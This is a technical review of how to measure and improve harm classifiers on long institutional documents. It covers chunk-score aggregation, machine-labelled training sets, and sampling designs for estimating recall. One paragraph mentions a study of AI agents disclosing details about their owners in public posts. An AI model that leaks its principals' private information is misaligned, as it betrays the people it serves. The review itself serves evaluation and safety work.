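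The three methods ranked the documents differently. One document of 9,917 characters scored 0.09 when sent whole, 0.21 with the smaller chunks and 0.24 with the larger ones. Prabhumoye and colleagues conclude that averaging chunk scores can't substitute for a whole-document score when a document is too long to send at once.

Five of the ten documents were shorter than 5,000 characters, so their larger chunk was the whole document. For each of the other five, both chunk averages were higher than the whole-document score. The mean rose from 0.16 to 0.25 with the smaller chunks and to 0.23 with the larger ones. This fits the Supreme Court study's finding that extra text lowers a score, although that study measured it with Toxigen.

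But truncation might explain the differences just as well. If Perspective already scored only the first 501 characters of each text, the "whole" score of a 10,000-character document covered 5% of it. Splitting the document into chunks of 5,000 characters would raise the coverage to 10%, and chunks of 2,000 characters would raise it to 25%. The experiment would have compared the opening of a document with a sample that included later passages. It also has no human labels, so it can't show which score was closest to the truth. None of the scores reached 0.4, so no verdict at a threshold of 0.5 would have changed.

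### Harm spread over several chunks

Any rule that combines scores from chunks that were classified separately fails when no chunk is harmful on its own. For example, one chunk may name a group, and a later chunk may say that a committee wants the group removed without repeating its name.

*A Bootstrapped Model to Detect Abuse and Intent in White Supremacist Corpora* (Simons and Skillicorn, 2020) addresses a similar problem: finding writers who combine abuse with an intention to act, when they might express the two in neighbouring sentences. It scores each segment, roughly a sentence, for abuse and for intent. For every run of three adjacent segments, it multiplies the highest abuse score by the highest intent score, and the document gets the largest product. If one segment scores 0.9 for abuse and 0.1 for intent, and the next scores the reverse, each has a product of only 0.09, but a run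 containing both scores 0.81.

Volunteers agreed with more than 80% of the intent model's predictions, but they labelled single segments, so their agreement doesn't show whether the document rule works. The rule would need careful testing on court opinions. "I must say" was among the phrases most strongly associated with intent in the training posts, so a judge who wrote it next to a quoted insult could get a high product of scores.

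Learned pooling can combine evidence more flexibly. In multiple instance learning, a model trains on labels for whole documents, with no indication of which part justifies the label. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, distinguish two ways to do this. A model can score every part and then pool the scores, or it can pool the parts' internal features and then score the result once. Their own model pools features by keeping each feature's highest value across the text, so it can combine different pieces of evidence from tokens that are far apart.

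Fujikawa and Sato also prove that averaging weakens the training signal when useful features are rare. If each useful feature is active in only 1 of 200 parts, the signal is at least 200 times as strong with the maximum as with the mean, leaving aside differences in the size of the parts' internal representations. They tested the model on false statements in chatbot answers, where the error is often confined to a few words, and on long answers it did at least as well as averaging. Harm in official reports can be just as sparse, but the result needs confirming there, and an archive would need enough labelled documents to train on.

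### Input limits of current services

Commercial moderation services often require operators to split long texts. Sightengine's *What is the maximum text length?* gives a 10,000-character limit for its text classifiers. LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* describes software that splits long prompts at the same limit before sending them to Microsoft's Prompt Shield, which checks for attempts to manipulate a chat system. Ayrshare, a social media service, recommends segments under 2,000 characters for its moderation tool.

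A 30,000-word report has about 180,000 characters, which makes 18 chunks at the 10,000-character limit and 90 at 2,000. If the false positive rate were 1% per chunk at either size, an any-chunk rule would flag 17% of harmless reports with the larger chunks and 60% with the smaller ones. An operator who follows a vendor's advice on splitting is therefore also choosing a false positive rate for whole documents, perhaps without noticing.

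Some software also has a combining rule built in. An unofficial client for OpenAI's moderation service, published by RageAgainstThePixel, has a method that splits long input into overlapping chunks and returns "true" at the first one flagged. This saves requests, but the operator doesn't learn how many chunks would have been flagged, so a murder appeal with many such chunks gets the same result as a report with one harmful paragraph.

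Rate limits matter less but can slow down the screening of an archive. OpenAI limits free users of *omni moderation latest* to 10,000 tokens a minute and 5,000 requests a day. A 30,000-word report would take about four minutes, and if each report were split into 200 chunks, the daily limit would cover 25 reports.

### Choosing a rule

The maximum chunk score is the best default for an archive that wants staff to find passages needing a warning or redaction, provided staff review only the flagged chunks. At a false positive rate of 1% per chunk, 1,000 harmless reports would produce about 2,000 flagged chunks, or 300,000 words to read. The flagged reports in full would total about 26 million words.

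Automatic blocking needs a stricter threshold, and the operator should calibrate it on whole documents. One way is to score 200 harmless reports from the same collection, record the highest chunk score in each, and choose a threshold that only ten of them exceed. This limits false alarms to about 5% of harmless documents without assuming that errors on different chunks are independent. If most harmful passages score below that threshold, the classifier isn't accurate enough to block documents of that length without human review.

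Developers filtering training data may not need a document verdict. Prabhumoye and colleagues cut documents into samples of 2,000 tokens, the amount their language model would process at once, and in one experiment replaced the 4% of samples that scored above 0.5. Applying this method to court opinions would remove the pages of quoted threats and keep the rest of the judgment, but the model would then learn from a ruling with some of its evidence missing.

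Comparisons between agencies or decades should use the share of equal-sized chunks flagged, because the maximum score rises with document length. The share and the mean score also suit documents that are harmful throughout, such as propaganda pamphlets. Noisy-OR is worth considering only for documents with few chunks, after recalibrating the low scores on text from the same collection.

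## Classifiers retrained on the documents they must read

No aggregation rule can correct chunk scores that are wrong. The obvious remedy is to train the classifier on the kind of text it will be used on, which largely removes covariate shift. Three projects have tried this, on old newspapers and books, on web pages, and on biology papers. None of them trained on court opinions or agency reports, but their texts share features with institutional documents. The newspapers contain old language and scanning errors, the web pages contain reports of harm, and the papers use a formal register.

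Labels were the main constraint in all three projects. Experts can carefully read a few hundred documents, but a classifier needs many thousands of labeled examples, so each project had a language model write some or nearly all of the labels.

### A Bible passage with a toxicity score of 0.99

Celadon is a toxicity classifier that the Paris company PleIAs built for Common Corpus, a large collection of openly licensed text for training language models. Much of the collection consists of books and newspapers from the 18th and 19th centuries that libraries have scanned. Before building Celadon, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, ran an existing classifier, trained on modern web text, over a sample and read the passages that scored highest. Many were harmless:

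- A newspaper report of a drunken man who cut his mother's throat scored 0.99.
- A Bible passage about forbidden food and tithes of corn, wine and oil also scored 0.99.
- A French text that copies out the inscriptions on church bells, with many capital letters and scanning errors, scored 0.97.

The murder report is full of violent words, which probably explains its score. The Bible passage isn't, and Arnett and colleagues suggest that archaic language caused its high score, but they didn't test this by rewriting the passage in modern English. They picked these examples from the top of the ranking, so the scores show how badly the classifier can fail but not how often. Raising the threshold wouldn't help much, because any threshold low enough to catch a useful share of real abuse would be below 0.97.

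### Two million labels from Llama 3.1

To train a replacement, Arnett and colleagues collected two million passages in nine languages from 13 collections of old books and newspapers. They call the labelled set ToxicCommons. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 scored each passage for bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability, and for violence. Each of the five scales runs from 0 to 3:

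- 0: the passage mentions stereotypes or violence without promoting them.
- 1: it implies a bias or suggests violence indirectly.
- 2: it clearly expresses a bias, but not aggressively.
- 3: it openly promotes hatred or calls for violence.

Llama was prompted to ignore vulgar language and look for implicit bias. In principle, this suits institutional documents well. A judge's quotation of a slur should score 0, and a committee's polite demand to remove certain families should score 2 or 3.

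People labelled only about 15 passages, all from American newspapers. Arnett and colleagues used these to choose Llama over two other models and to refine the prompt, so they had no human labels left to test the result, and they had none at all in the other eight languages. Even if Llama had matched the human labels on all 15 passages, its true error rate could have been as high as 18%.

Llama did not match the human scores on every passage. The paper compares scores for two of the passages. On an article about labour in the American South, Llama's scores were identical to the human ones. On a report of a shop fight with four drunken Native Americans, the human annotators gave 2 for origin and 0 for everything else, while Llama gave 3 for race, 3 for origin and 2 for violence. The human labels also contain mistakes. The paper's full list gives the shop fight an origin score of 0 rather than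 2, and the notes on three other passages list a derogatory word for Chinese people as a problem, though none of the three contains it.

The five scores are added up to decide what happens to a passage:

| Total score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0–3, with no single score of 3 | Keep unchanged |
| 4–6, or 3 from a single scale | Llama adds a content warning |
| 7–15 | Llama rewrites the passage |

Arnett and colleagues made these thresholds lenient on purpose, because public-domain text is scarce and they wanted to preserve its historical character. A murder report with a violence score of 2 and no other points stays unchanged. Because the scores are added together, a call to kill the members of one race could get 3 for race and 3 for violence, a total of 6, and receive only a warning, while a passage with mild prejudice against four kinds of people could total 8 and be rewritten.

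### Agreement with Llama

Running Llama on the whole collection would be slow, so Arnett and colleagues trained Celadon, a much smaller model, to reproduce Llama's scores. They trained it on about 640,000 of the passages Llama had labelled and tested it on another 133,000 of them.

| Scale | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Race or origin | 95.1% | 73.4% |
| Gender or sexuality | 95.5% | 71.4% |
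| Religion | 93.1% | 72.9% |
| Disability | 98.5% | 69.7% |
| Violence | 79.9% | 74.5% |

Ordinary accuracy is nearly meaningless here. About 98.0% of the test passages have a disability score of 0, so a program that always answered 0 would be almost as accurate as Celadon. Weighted accuracy counts the four possible scores equally. For race, Celadon reproduced 97.7% of Llama's 0s, 62.3% of its 1s, 69.6% of its 2s and 64.0% of its 3s, so the weighted accuracy is

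(97.7% + 62.3% + 69.6% + 64.0%) / 4 = 73.4%

A program that always answered 0 would get 25%. Some of Celadon's remaining errors are large. Of the 2,565 passages to which Llama gave the highest race score, Celadon gave 544 (21%) a score of 0.

Every figure in the table measures agreement with another model. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes Celadon's performance as comparable to Llama's at more than 40 times the speed. The speed is well documented, since Celadon takes five minutes to process 100,000 passages and Llama takes about three and a half hours. But when the two models disagree, nobody knows which is right. The 2024 paper also doesn't give Celadon's scores for the murder report, the Bible passage or the church bells, which would have been the simplest check that retraining had fixed the original problem.

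Langlais and colleagues also caution that Celadon "may not generalise without adaptation to web-text corpora". Retraining has therefore moved the mismatch between training data and input to a different kind of text. The same caution should apply to official documents such as court opinions. About a fifth of Common Corpus is legal, financial and administrative text, but Celadon's training passages all came from the cultural collections.

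### Mistakes in the labels

Arnett and colleagues print several passages that received Llama's top score, along with the model's reasons, some of which are plainly wrong. One passage, a demand that nuns be free to leave their convents, scored 3 for gender bias. The reason given was that the text makes assumptions about women who want to leave prison. Another passage, about votes for women in Utah, scored 3 for religious bias because it calls non-Mormons "Gentiles", a standard term in Utah.

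Other examples can't be old newspaper text, although the paper lists them as such. One describes a terrorist who was radicalised online and recruits through social media, and another ends with a chatbot's refusal to continue. They most likely came from the language model that PleIAs used to correct scanning errors before labelling, since Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that it can rewrite badly damaged text instead of correcting it. Both of the paper's examples of extreme bias about disability also read like modern generated text. Only 325 training passages had the top score on the disability scale, so Celadon may have learned part of its rarest category from generated text.

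Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, also tested Llama as a labeller, using the same 8-billion-parameter version to score web pages from 0 to 5. It frequently gave 4 or 5 to pages that human reviewers and GPT-4o-mini scored 0. An article about motorised sunglasses got a 4, partly for a "suggestion of self-harm". They chose Qwen 2.5 7B instead. Llama may have done better with Arnett and colleagues' prompt, which set a high bar for the top score. But Arnett and colleagues also found Llama very sensitive to any description of violence, which was their main complaint about the web-trained classifier they wanted to replace.

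A classifier is more likely to copy its labeller's mistakes if they follow a pattern than if they are random. Suppose a labeller is wrong about 10% of texts. If the errors are random, each kind of text still gets the right label nine times out of ten, and a classifier with enough examples can learn the correct rule. It will then be right almost every time but agree with the labeller only 90% of the time. Now suppose the errors are all on crime reports, which make up 10% of the texts and which the labeller always wrongly marks as harmful. The classifier will learn to do the same, so it will agree with the labeller 100% of the time but be right only 90% of the time. A test against the labeller's own labels would therefore rank the second classifier above the first, even though the first is more accurate.

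### HarmFormer and pages that report harm

Mendu and colleagues checked their labelling model much more carefully. Their three labels separate text that promotes harm (Toxic) from text that discusses it (Topical). To check the model, they first ran a broad prompt over a million web pages to find anything close to a harmful topic, which left about 50,000. From these they selected pages on five kinds of harm and added some unrelated ones, for a total of 491. Two in-house experts labelled every page, and their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

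Mendu and colleagues then developed a labelling prompt for GPT-4o. On the expert-labelled pages, GPT-4o identified Toxic pages with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. With the same prompt, recall was only 0.55 for Gemini 2 Flash, 0.23 for Gemma 2 27B and 0.03 for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. An archive that switches to a cheaper or newer labelling model therefore has to check the new model against human labels, even if the prompt stays the same.

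GPT-4o labelled three million web pages with this prompt, and about 253,000 of them became the training set for HarmFormer. HarmFormer builds on Longformer, a language model designed for long inputs. The table compares HarmFormer with other models on pages labelled by GPT-4o.

| Model | Maximum input (tokens) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, as released | 512 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
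| HateBERT, retrained | 512 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Longformer, retrained | 512 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Longformer, retrained (HarmFormer) | 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Retraining more than doubled HateBERT's F1, while doubling Longformer's input length added two points. Part of HateBERT's gain comes from training for a broader task, since its makers built it to detect abusive language and the test also covers fraud, drugs and misinformation. The small gain from length could mean that most pages can be classified from their opening text, or that few of them are long. Mendu and colleagues do not break the results down by page length, so their study doesn't show how well HarmFormer does on the longest pages. HarmFormer's input covers about 770 words, so a 30,000-word report would still need about 40 chunks.

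HarmFormer has no published results on the 491 expert-labelled pages, but a rough estimate is possible. GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages there. If HarmFormer finds 81% of those, it finds at least 64% of all toxic pages, and 85% if it also catches every one that GPT-4o missed. HarmFormer's only published test against human labels uses OpenAI's short moderation examples. Its F1 there was 0.73, higher than Perspective (0.66) and Llama Guard 3 (0.70 at best) but lower than the GPT-4o prompt that supplied its training labels (0.80).

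HarmFormer is weakest on hate and violence, where its F1 is 0.51. It sometimes flags pages that only report such incidents, and Mendu and colleagues attribute some of these false alarms to GPT-4o, the labelling model, which makes the same mistake. This is the clearest sign in any of the three projects that an error passed from the labelling model to the classifier. The test could detect it only because GPT-4o's labels were inconsistent. If GPT-4o had labelled every news report of an attack as Toxic, HarmFormer would have learned to do the same, and the test would have counted those verdicts as correct. A court archive would therefore need its own human labels for reports of this kind.

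### A word list followed by a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a language model from learning about dangerous biology by removing the relevant documents from its training data. This kind of harm depends on technical content, and dangerous instructions are just as dangerous when quoted, so the difference between use and mention matters less than it does for insults.

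The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. Llama 3.3 70B extracted the terms from 15,231 papers in a collection that subject experts had put together for a benchmark. Any document with at least two of the terms goes on to the second stage, a trained classifier. Only 8.4% of documents in the main training data reached the classifier, and 9.4% in the smaller set used in the last phase of training.

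The word list misses very little but raises many false alarms. On test documents from the expert collection, including rewritten versions, it had 98% recall and 58% precision, which implies that it flagged about half of the harmless documents. Precision dropped to 44% when O'Brien and colleagues added web pages labelled by Llama. They chose those pages only from ones the list had already flagged, so neither figure measures the list's precision on the web as a whole.

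The classifier is meant to clear the false alarms. It is a version of the language model ModernBERT, trained on about 198,000 documents. Papers from the expert collection make up 37% of these. O'Brien and colleagues worried that a classifier trained on papers would recognise only papers, so they had a language model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles. These rewrites make up another 32%, and the remaining 30% are web pages labelled by Llama. Rewriting gets more use out of the expert labels, and an archive could do the same by rewriting labelled passages in the style of its own records. The risk is that a rewrite may omit the harmful content but still be labelled harmful.

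In the last-phase data, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents the word list had flagged, so the share removed fell from 9.4% to 5.0%. These figures don't measure how many of the cleared documents were harmless. The published error rates cover only the word list, and O'Brien and colleagues did not measure errors on the actual training data because labelling enough of it would have been too much work.

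O'Brien and colleagues looked at random samples of the documents that the full filter removed. The examples they print include a news story about oil prices, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament, a question about protecting software from copying, and a French translation exercise that mentions drought. The first two probably triggered the filter because they mention COVID-19. The filter may have removed the translation exercise because the classifier's training text was all in English. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that their filters probably have high false positive rates.

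For documents longer than ModernBERT's 8,192-token window, the program scores chunks and removes the document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. A 30,000-word report makes only about five window-sized chunks, which limits false alarms but lets more harmless text dilute a harmful passage. The very low threshold may partly offset this dilution. Long documents are also more likely to match the word list, because a match requires two terms whatever the length. A health agency's annual report could easily contain "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", which are both on the list.

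The best evidence that the filter works comes from language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on the filtered data. The table gives average scores on questions about the target biology and on four general benchmarks.

| Filter | Target biology | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the last phase | 30.4% | 57.9% |
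| Word list and classifier throughout | 30.5% | 57.4% |

The models learned much less of the target biology, so the filter can't have missed much. Adding the classifier kept nearly all of that effect, and general scores were about two points higher than with the word list alone. But the general benchmarks are a weak test for false alarms. They cover things like school subjects and everyday reasoning, so a model could do well on them even if the filter had deleted every public health report in the collection.

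### What common filters remove

A developer can find out what kinds of text a filter deletes without labelling any text as harmful. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven common filters to web pages from 2024 and counted the mentions of real people in the sentences or pages each filter removed. They used the public database Wikidata to sort the people by gender and origin. The "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows four of the filters.

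| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |

Profanity-check removed mentions of Western women about four times as often as mentions of Western men. A developer may want some of these removals, since the most common occupation among the Western women removed was pornographic actor. The study had no human labels to distinguish such cases from mistakes. The choice of filter greatly affects which sentences are removed, since profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged.

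O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter removed 5–9% of documents, more than any of these four filters removed in any group. Their breakdown by source shows that most of the removed documents were scientific papers or web pages, as intended. A breakdown by subject would show whether the filter also removed public health reports. Arnett and colleagues published no audit of Celadon's removals by group or subject. A court archive could run one with the records it already has, by comparing removal rates for civil rights cases, sexual assault appeals and tax disputes. If the rates differed widely, staff would know which opinions to read first.

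### The cost of labels

Machine labels took little computation to produce. Llama would need about 69 hours on one high-end chip to label all two million passages at the speed Arnett and colleagues report. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their whole filter took less than 1% of the computation used to train the language model, and about two thirds of that went into producing labels and rewrites. Human labels were scarce, and the projects used them in different ways.

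| | Celadon | HarmFormer | Biology filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts labelled or sorted by people | About 15 | 491 | About 74,000 papers in the training set |
| Main use of these texts | Choosing the labelling model and refining its prompt | Developing and testing the labelling prompt | Building the word list and training the classifier |
| Texts labelled by a model | 2 million | 3 million | About 60,000 in the training set, plus 64,000 rewrites |
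| Published test of the final classifier | Agreement with Llama | Agreement with GPT-4o, and OpenAI's short examples | Effect on language models trained on the filtered data |

The biology filter had so many expert-sorted papers only because a benchmark's makers had already collected them. Few archives will have a similar collection for harmful passages in their own records.

All three classifiers probably suit their target text better than a comment classifier would, and HarmFormer's comparison with HateBERT suggests that the gain can be large. But none of the projects published its final classifier's error rate against human labels on the text it was built for. Mendu and colleagues already had 491 expert-labelled pages, so they could have calculated this rate for HarmFormer in minutes. An archive that can afford only a few hundred human labels should keep most of them for measuring this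 error rate and use a model to label the training set.

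## Testing a filter on documents unlike its training data

An archive that can label some of its documents by hand can test a filter on them directly. But harmful documents are rare, so most of the labels go to harmless ones, and the estimate of recall depends on a handful of cases.

### What the raters should label

An archive can label whole documents or single passages. Document labels, like the filter's final verdict, apply to the whole document, but someone who reads 250 words a minute needs two hours for a 30,000-word report, so 1,000 reports would take about a year of full-time work. Document labels can also count a filter as correct when it flags a report for the wrong reason, such as a harmless autopsy description on page 12, and misses a call for violence on page 80.

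Passage labels reveal this kind of luck and cost much less. Staff can draw 150-word chunks at random and read each one with the surrounding pages, which they need to recognise a quotation. This measures recall over passages, but an archive that blocks whole reports needs recall over reports. Chunks from one report also resemble each other, so 500 chunks from 50 reports carry less information than 500 from 500 reports.

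Raters should record whether a document uses harmful language or only quotes it, whatever the policy says about quotations. Suppose 50 of 500 flagged reports use harmful language and another 60 only quote it. The filter's precision is 10% if the archive accepts quotations and 22% if it doesn't. Because the two groups are recorded separately, staff can recalculate precision after a policy change without rereading the reports.

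At least part of the sample needs two raters who work independently and don't know the filter's scores. In *ARHN* (2026), a paper on training search systems, two assessors labelled the same 500 items without seeing the model's predictions, then discussed each disagreement and settled on one label. Staff should calculate kappa from the labels given before the discussion, on a sample with plenty of suspected harm, because a kappa based on two or three harmful documents is very unstable. If kappa is low, the labelling rule needs work before anyone tests a filter. With labels as inconsistent as Alvarez and Morrier's for Canadian parliamentary questions, a filter's measured recall would depend heavily on which rater's labels were used.

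### Recall from 1,000 labels

Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of an archive's 100,000 reports. Staff label 500 of the flagged reports and 500 of the others, both chosen at random. They find 50 harmful reports in the flagged sample and one in the unflagged sample. Scaled up to the whole archive, this gives

harmful and flagged: 1,000 × 50/500 = 100

harmful and missed: 99,000 × 1/500 = 198

recall = 100 / (100 + 198) ≈ 34%

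Without scaling the sample to the archive, both recall and the false positive rate would be badly wrong. The filter caught 50 of the 51 harmful reports in the sample, a recall of 98%. But each flagged report in the sample represents two in the archive, while each unflagged one represents 198, so the estimated recall in the archive is only about 34%. The false positive rate falls from 47% in the sample to 0.9% in the archive.

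An evaluation can also understate how much a classifier misses by dividing by the wrong total. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) checked a classifier that looks for posts in which AI agents reveal details about their owners. Raters found 6 missed disclosures among 361 unflagged posts, which the paper reports as a false negative rate of 1.7%. But that is the share of unflagged posts that were misses, and the share of disclosures that the classifier missed could be far higher. In the archive, 0.2% of unflagged reports are misses, yet the filter misses 66% of the harmful reports.

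The estimate of 34% is also very uncertain. With one miss found in 500 unflagged reports, the exact 95% interval for the miss rate among unflagged reports runs from 0.005% to 1.1%, or from 5 to about 1,100 missed reports. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 95%, even if the count of 100 flagged harmful reports is exact. If a second rater decides that the one miss was only a quotation, the estimate rises to 100%, but the data would still be compatible with about 730 misses and a recall of 12%.

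Lawyers have the same problem when they search millions of files for evidence they must hand over to the other side. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) points out that people who check their own searches have a perverse incentive to label few documents, since a smaller sample is less likely to include a document the search missed. The recall estimate can also be biased. In one of Webber's examples, with 100 labels in each group, the true recall is 25% but the estimates average 31%.

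The usual margin-of-error formula, based on the normal distribution, is also unreliable here. In Webber's simulations of legal searches, its 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time on average. For one team in a real evaluation, the interval ran from 49% to 107%. Webber recommends simulating many plausible values for the number of relevant documents in each group, calculating recall for each pair of values, and reporting the middle 95% of the results. In the simulations, these intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time on average.

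### Where to spend more labels

Labeling more randomly sampled items improves the estimate of a rate slowly. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) calculated how many labels it takes to estimate a rate to within a fifth of its value. A rate of 1% takes about 9,500 labels, and a rate of 0.1% takes about 96,000.

One proposed method is stratified sampling, which uses a classifier's scores to divide the unflagged texts into groups. People label a random sample from each group, and the estimate weights each group by its size. A poor classifier makes the groups less useful, but it can't bias the estimate, because people supply the labels. An archive can therefore use the scores of the filter it is testing.

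Suppose the filter's threshold is 0.5. Of the 99,000 unflagged reports, 4,000 score from 0.2 to 0.5 and 95,000 score lower. The table compares four ways to sample these reports, using invented results. The ranges for the divided samples are approximate because they are sums of the 95% limits for each group.

| Labels on unflagged reports | Harmful reports found | Range for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 1 | 8–95% |
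| 250 middling, 250 low | 11 middling, 0 low | 6–53% |
| 5,000 at random | 10 | 22–51% |
| 2,000 middling, 3,000 low | 88 middling, 0 low | 23–41% |

With 500 labels, sampling the middling scores more heavily cuts the range almost in half, but only from one side. Finding 11 misses rules out good recall, but even if all 250 low-scoring reports sampled are harmless, there could still be almost 1,400 misses among the 95,000. To rule out more than 100 misses there, staff would have to read about 3,500 low-scoring reports and find nothing harmful.

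A small pilot sample can show how to divide the labels. The most efficient number for each group is proportional to

N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the group's size and p is the share of it that is harmful. If p is 4.4% for the middling group and 0.02% for the low group, about 38% of the labels should go to the middling group. That is a very heavy dose for 4% of the unflagged reports, but most of the labels still go to the bottom.

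A second classifier can also divide the reports into groups. Suppose it flags 1,000 reports that the filter passed, and staff find 30 harmful reports in a sample of 200 from these and none in 300 of the remaining reports. The range for recall is then about 7–49%. This works best when the two classifiers make different mistakes, as a guard model and a classifier trained on old newspapers might. The legal evaluation that Webber analysed similarly grouped documents by which teams had retrieved them.

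In a simulation by Wei and colleagues using real comments from the Civil Comments dataset, the best design needed up to half as many labels as random sampling. On six Reddit communities, they estimated a 15–42% reduction in labels, even though the classifier that formed the groups had been trained on a different community. The reduction may be smaller for an archive whose documents look nothing like the classifier's training data.

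Webber also looked at how to split labels between flagged and unflagged documents. Across a range of searches, using 20% of the labels on flagged documents and 80% on unflagged ones gave an interval for recall reasonably close to the narrowest, but made the estimate of precision less certain.

### Using a language model as the rater

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that when harm is this rare, a language model's false alarms distort the count far more than its misses do. If a model read all 99,000 unflagged reports in the archive and caught all 198 that the filter missed, a false positive rate of 1% would still raise its count to about 1,190.

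Models can also miss harm that people recognise. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a test on Bengali social media, language models missed an average of 80% of the 46 posts that human annotators marked as hateful.

If the labelling model's recall r and false positive rate f are known, staff can correct the share m that it labels harmful:

true share = (m − f) / (r − f)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more refined method of this kind, which combines a small set labelled by both people and the model with a much larger set labelled only by the model. It assumes that the model's error rates are the same in both sets. The correction works poorly when harm is rare. If the true miss rate is 0.2% and f is 1%, staff would need to know f to within about 0.1 percentage points, which would take nearly 40,000 human labels. The model is more useful as the second classifier in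 a stratified sample, where people check what it finds.

### Estimates without labels from the archive

Several methods try to estimate a filter's performance on a new collection from labels on the source data, the filter's own scores, or other classifiers. Each reduces the need for new labels by making an assumption that the archive can't check without them.

Importance weighting assumes that the source and the archive share a labelling rule and that the source includes every kind of text in the archive. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that, as a source sample grows, its effective share approaches a fixed value that depends only on how much the two collections differ. If 4% of the labelled comments are effective, about 4% will still be effective after collecting ten times as many. Stratified sampling also uses weights, but staff know them exactly because they chose the sampling rates.

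*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, which estimates a filter's accuracy from its confidence in its verdicts. If a filter is right about 95% of comments, the operator finds the confidence level that 95% of its verdicts on comments exceed, say 0.8. If only 90% of its verdicts on the archive exceed 0.8, the estimated accuracy there is 90%. This assumes that confidence falls as much as accuracy does. If the filter confidently passes a committee's polite demand to expel certain families, the estimate stays high even though the verdict is wrong. The confidence level also suits only one model, as Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Evaluate*, so the operator has to find a new level whenever the model changes.

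Even a perfect estimate of accuracy would be of little use to the archive, because a filter that flagged nothing would be 99.7% accurate. Wei and colleagues built a keyword filter for Civil Comments that was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

Deng and colleagues got better results on images by also rewarding a model for spreading its predictions across all the classes. They caution that such measures may be less reliable when the classes are very unequal in size. Archives normally have this imbalance, and a good filter should put nearly every document in the "harmless" class.

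Comparing two filters can reveal misses more directly. If their mistakes are independent, the tested filter's recall equals the share of the second filter's correct flags that the tested filter also raised. People need to check only the flagged documents. But suppose that 148 of the archive's 298 harmful reports are so formally worded that both filters miss them. Of the other 150, the tested filter catches 100 and the second catches 90, including 60 that both catch. The tested filter's estimated recall is 60/90, or 67%, but its true recall is 100/298, or 34%. Two filters trained on similar comments are likely to share such blind spots.

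### Twenty labels and a thousand unlabelled texts

*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines several classifiers' scores with a few human labels. The method treats the scores as a mixture of two groups, harmful and harmless texts. It starts with a guess at each unlabelled text's group, based on the classifiers' average score. It then estimates the typical scores in each group, uses them to improve the guesses, and repeats until the groups are stable. Human labels stay fixed throughout. Finally, it assigns labels to the other texts according to each one's estimated chance of being harmful, and calculates accuracy, ECE or any other measure from these labels.

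On five two-class tasks, including toxicity in Civil Comments, accuracy estimates made from 20 labels and 1,000 unlabelled texts were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and ECE estimates by 1.9 points. These errors are small for so few labels. The error was 8.5 points for a measure closer to what an archive needs, which summarises precision at every level of recall. The advantage over using the labels alone fell from 5.6 times with 20 labels to 1.6 times with 100.

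The labelled and unlabelled texts have to come from the same distribution, so an archive can't combine labelled comments with its own unlabelled reports. Shanmugam and colleagues leave that case to future work. The method also has trouble when harm is rare. If 0.3% of the reports are harmful, a random sample of 20 has a 94% chance of containing none, and then nothing in the sample links either group to harm. The method could easily divide the archive into murder appeals and tax rulings, which differ far more in their scores than quoted and direct threats do.

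### A limit on what unlabelled text can do

In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) proved that unlimited unlabelled text can't make up for having too few labels. The result applies when the model's developer may already have had the labelled examples, as with a public benchmark, and the evaluator can run the model on unlimited new text. For the error in the estimate to shrink to zero, the evaluator still needs enough labels to determine the correct labelling rule. In general, that takes about as many labels as the VC dimension of the set of rules that might be correct, which is the size of the largest group of texts that those rules can label in every possible way.

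The idea of the proof applies well to an archive. Suppose one rule exempts quotations and another doesn't, and the labelled examples include no quotations. A developer picks one of the rules at random and builds a model that follows it perfectly. The model makes no errors if that rule is correct, and gets every quotation wrong if it isn't. Its outputs are the same either way, so the evaluator can't tell from them which rule is correct, even after running the model on a million more reports.

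Nobody knows the VC dimension of the plausible rules for harm, so an archive can't use the theorem to calculate how many labels it needs. If the developer has never had the test sample, the number depends on the desired margin of error and confidence, however complex the rule is. This is a good reason for an archive to keep its test labels private and avoid using them to adjust the filter. By a standard formula, 738 random labels are enough to put the measured error rate within 5 percentage points of the true rate with 95% probability. Measuring recall to the same standard requires 738 harmful documents, because harmless ones don't count towards recall.

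Talwar also proves that an old labelled sample, with no new text, is enough only if a small number of inputs make up most of what the model receives. That may be true of a transit company's chatbot, which repeatedly gets the same question about monthly passes, but long reports hardly ever repeat.

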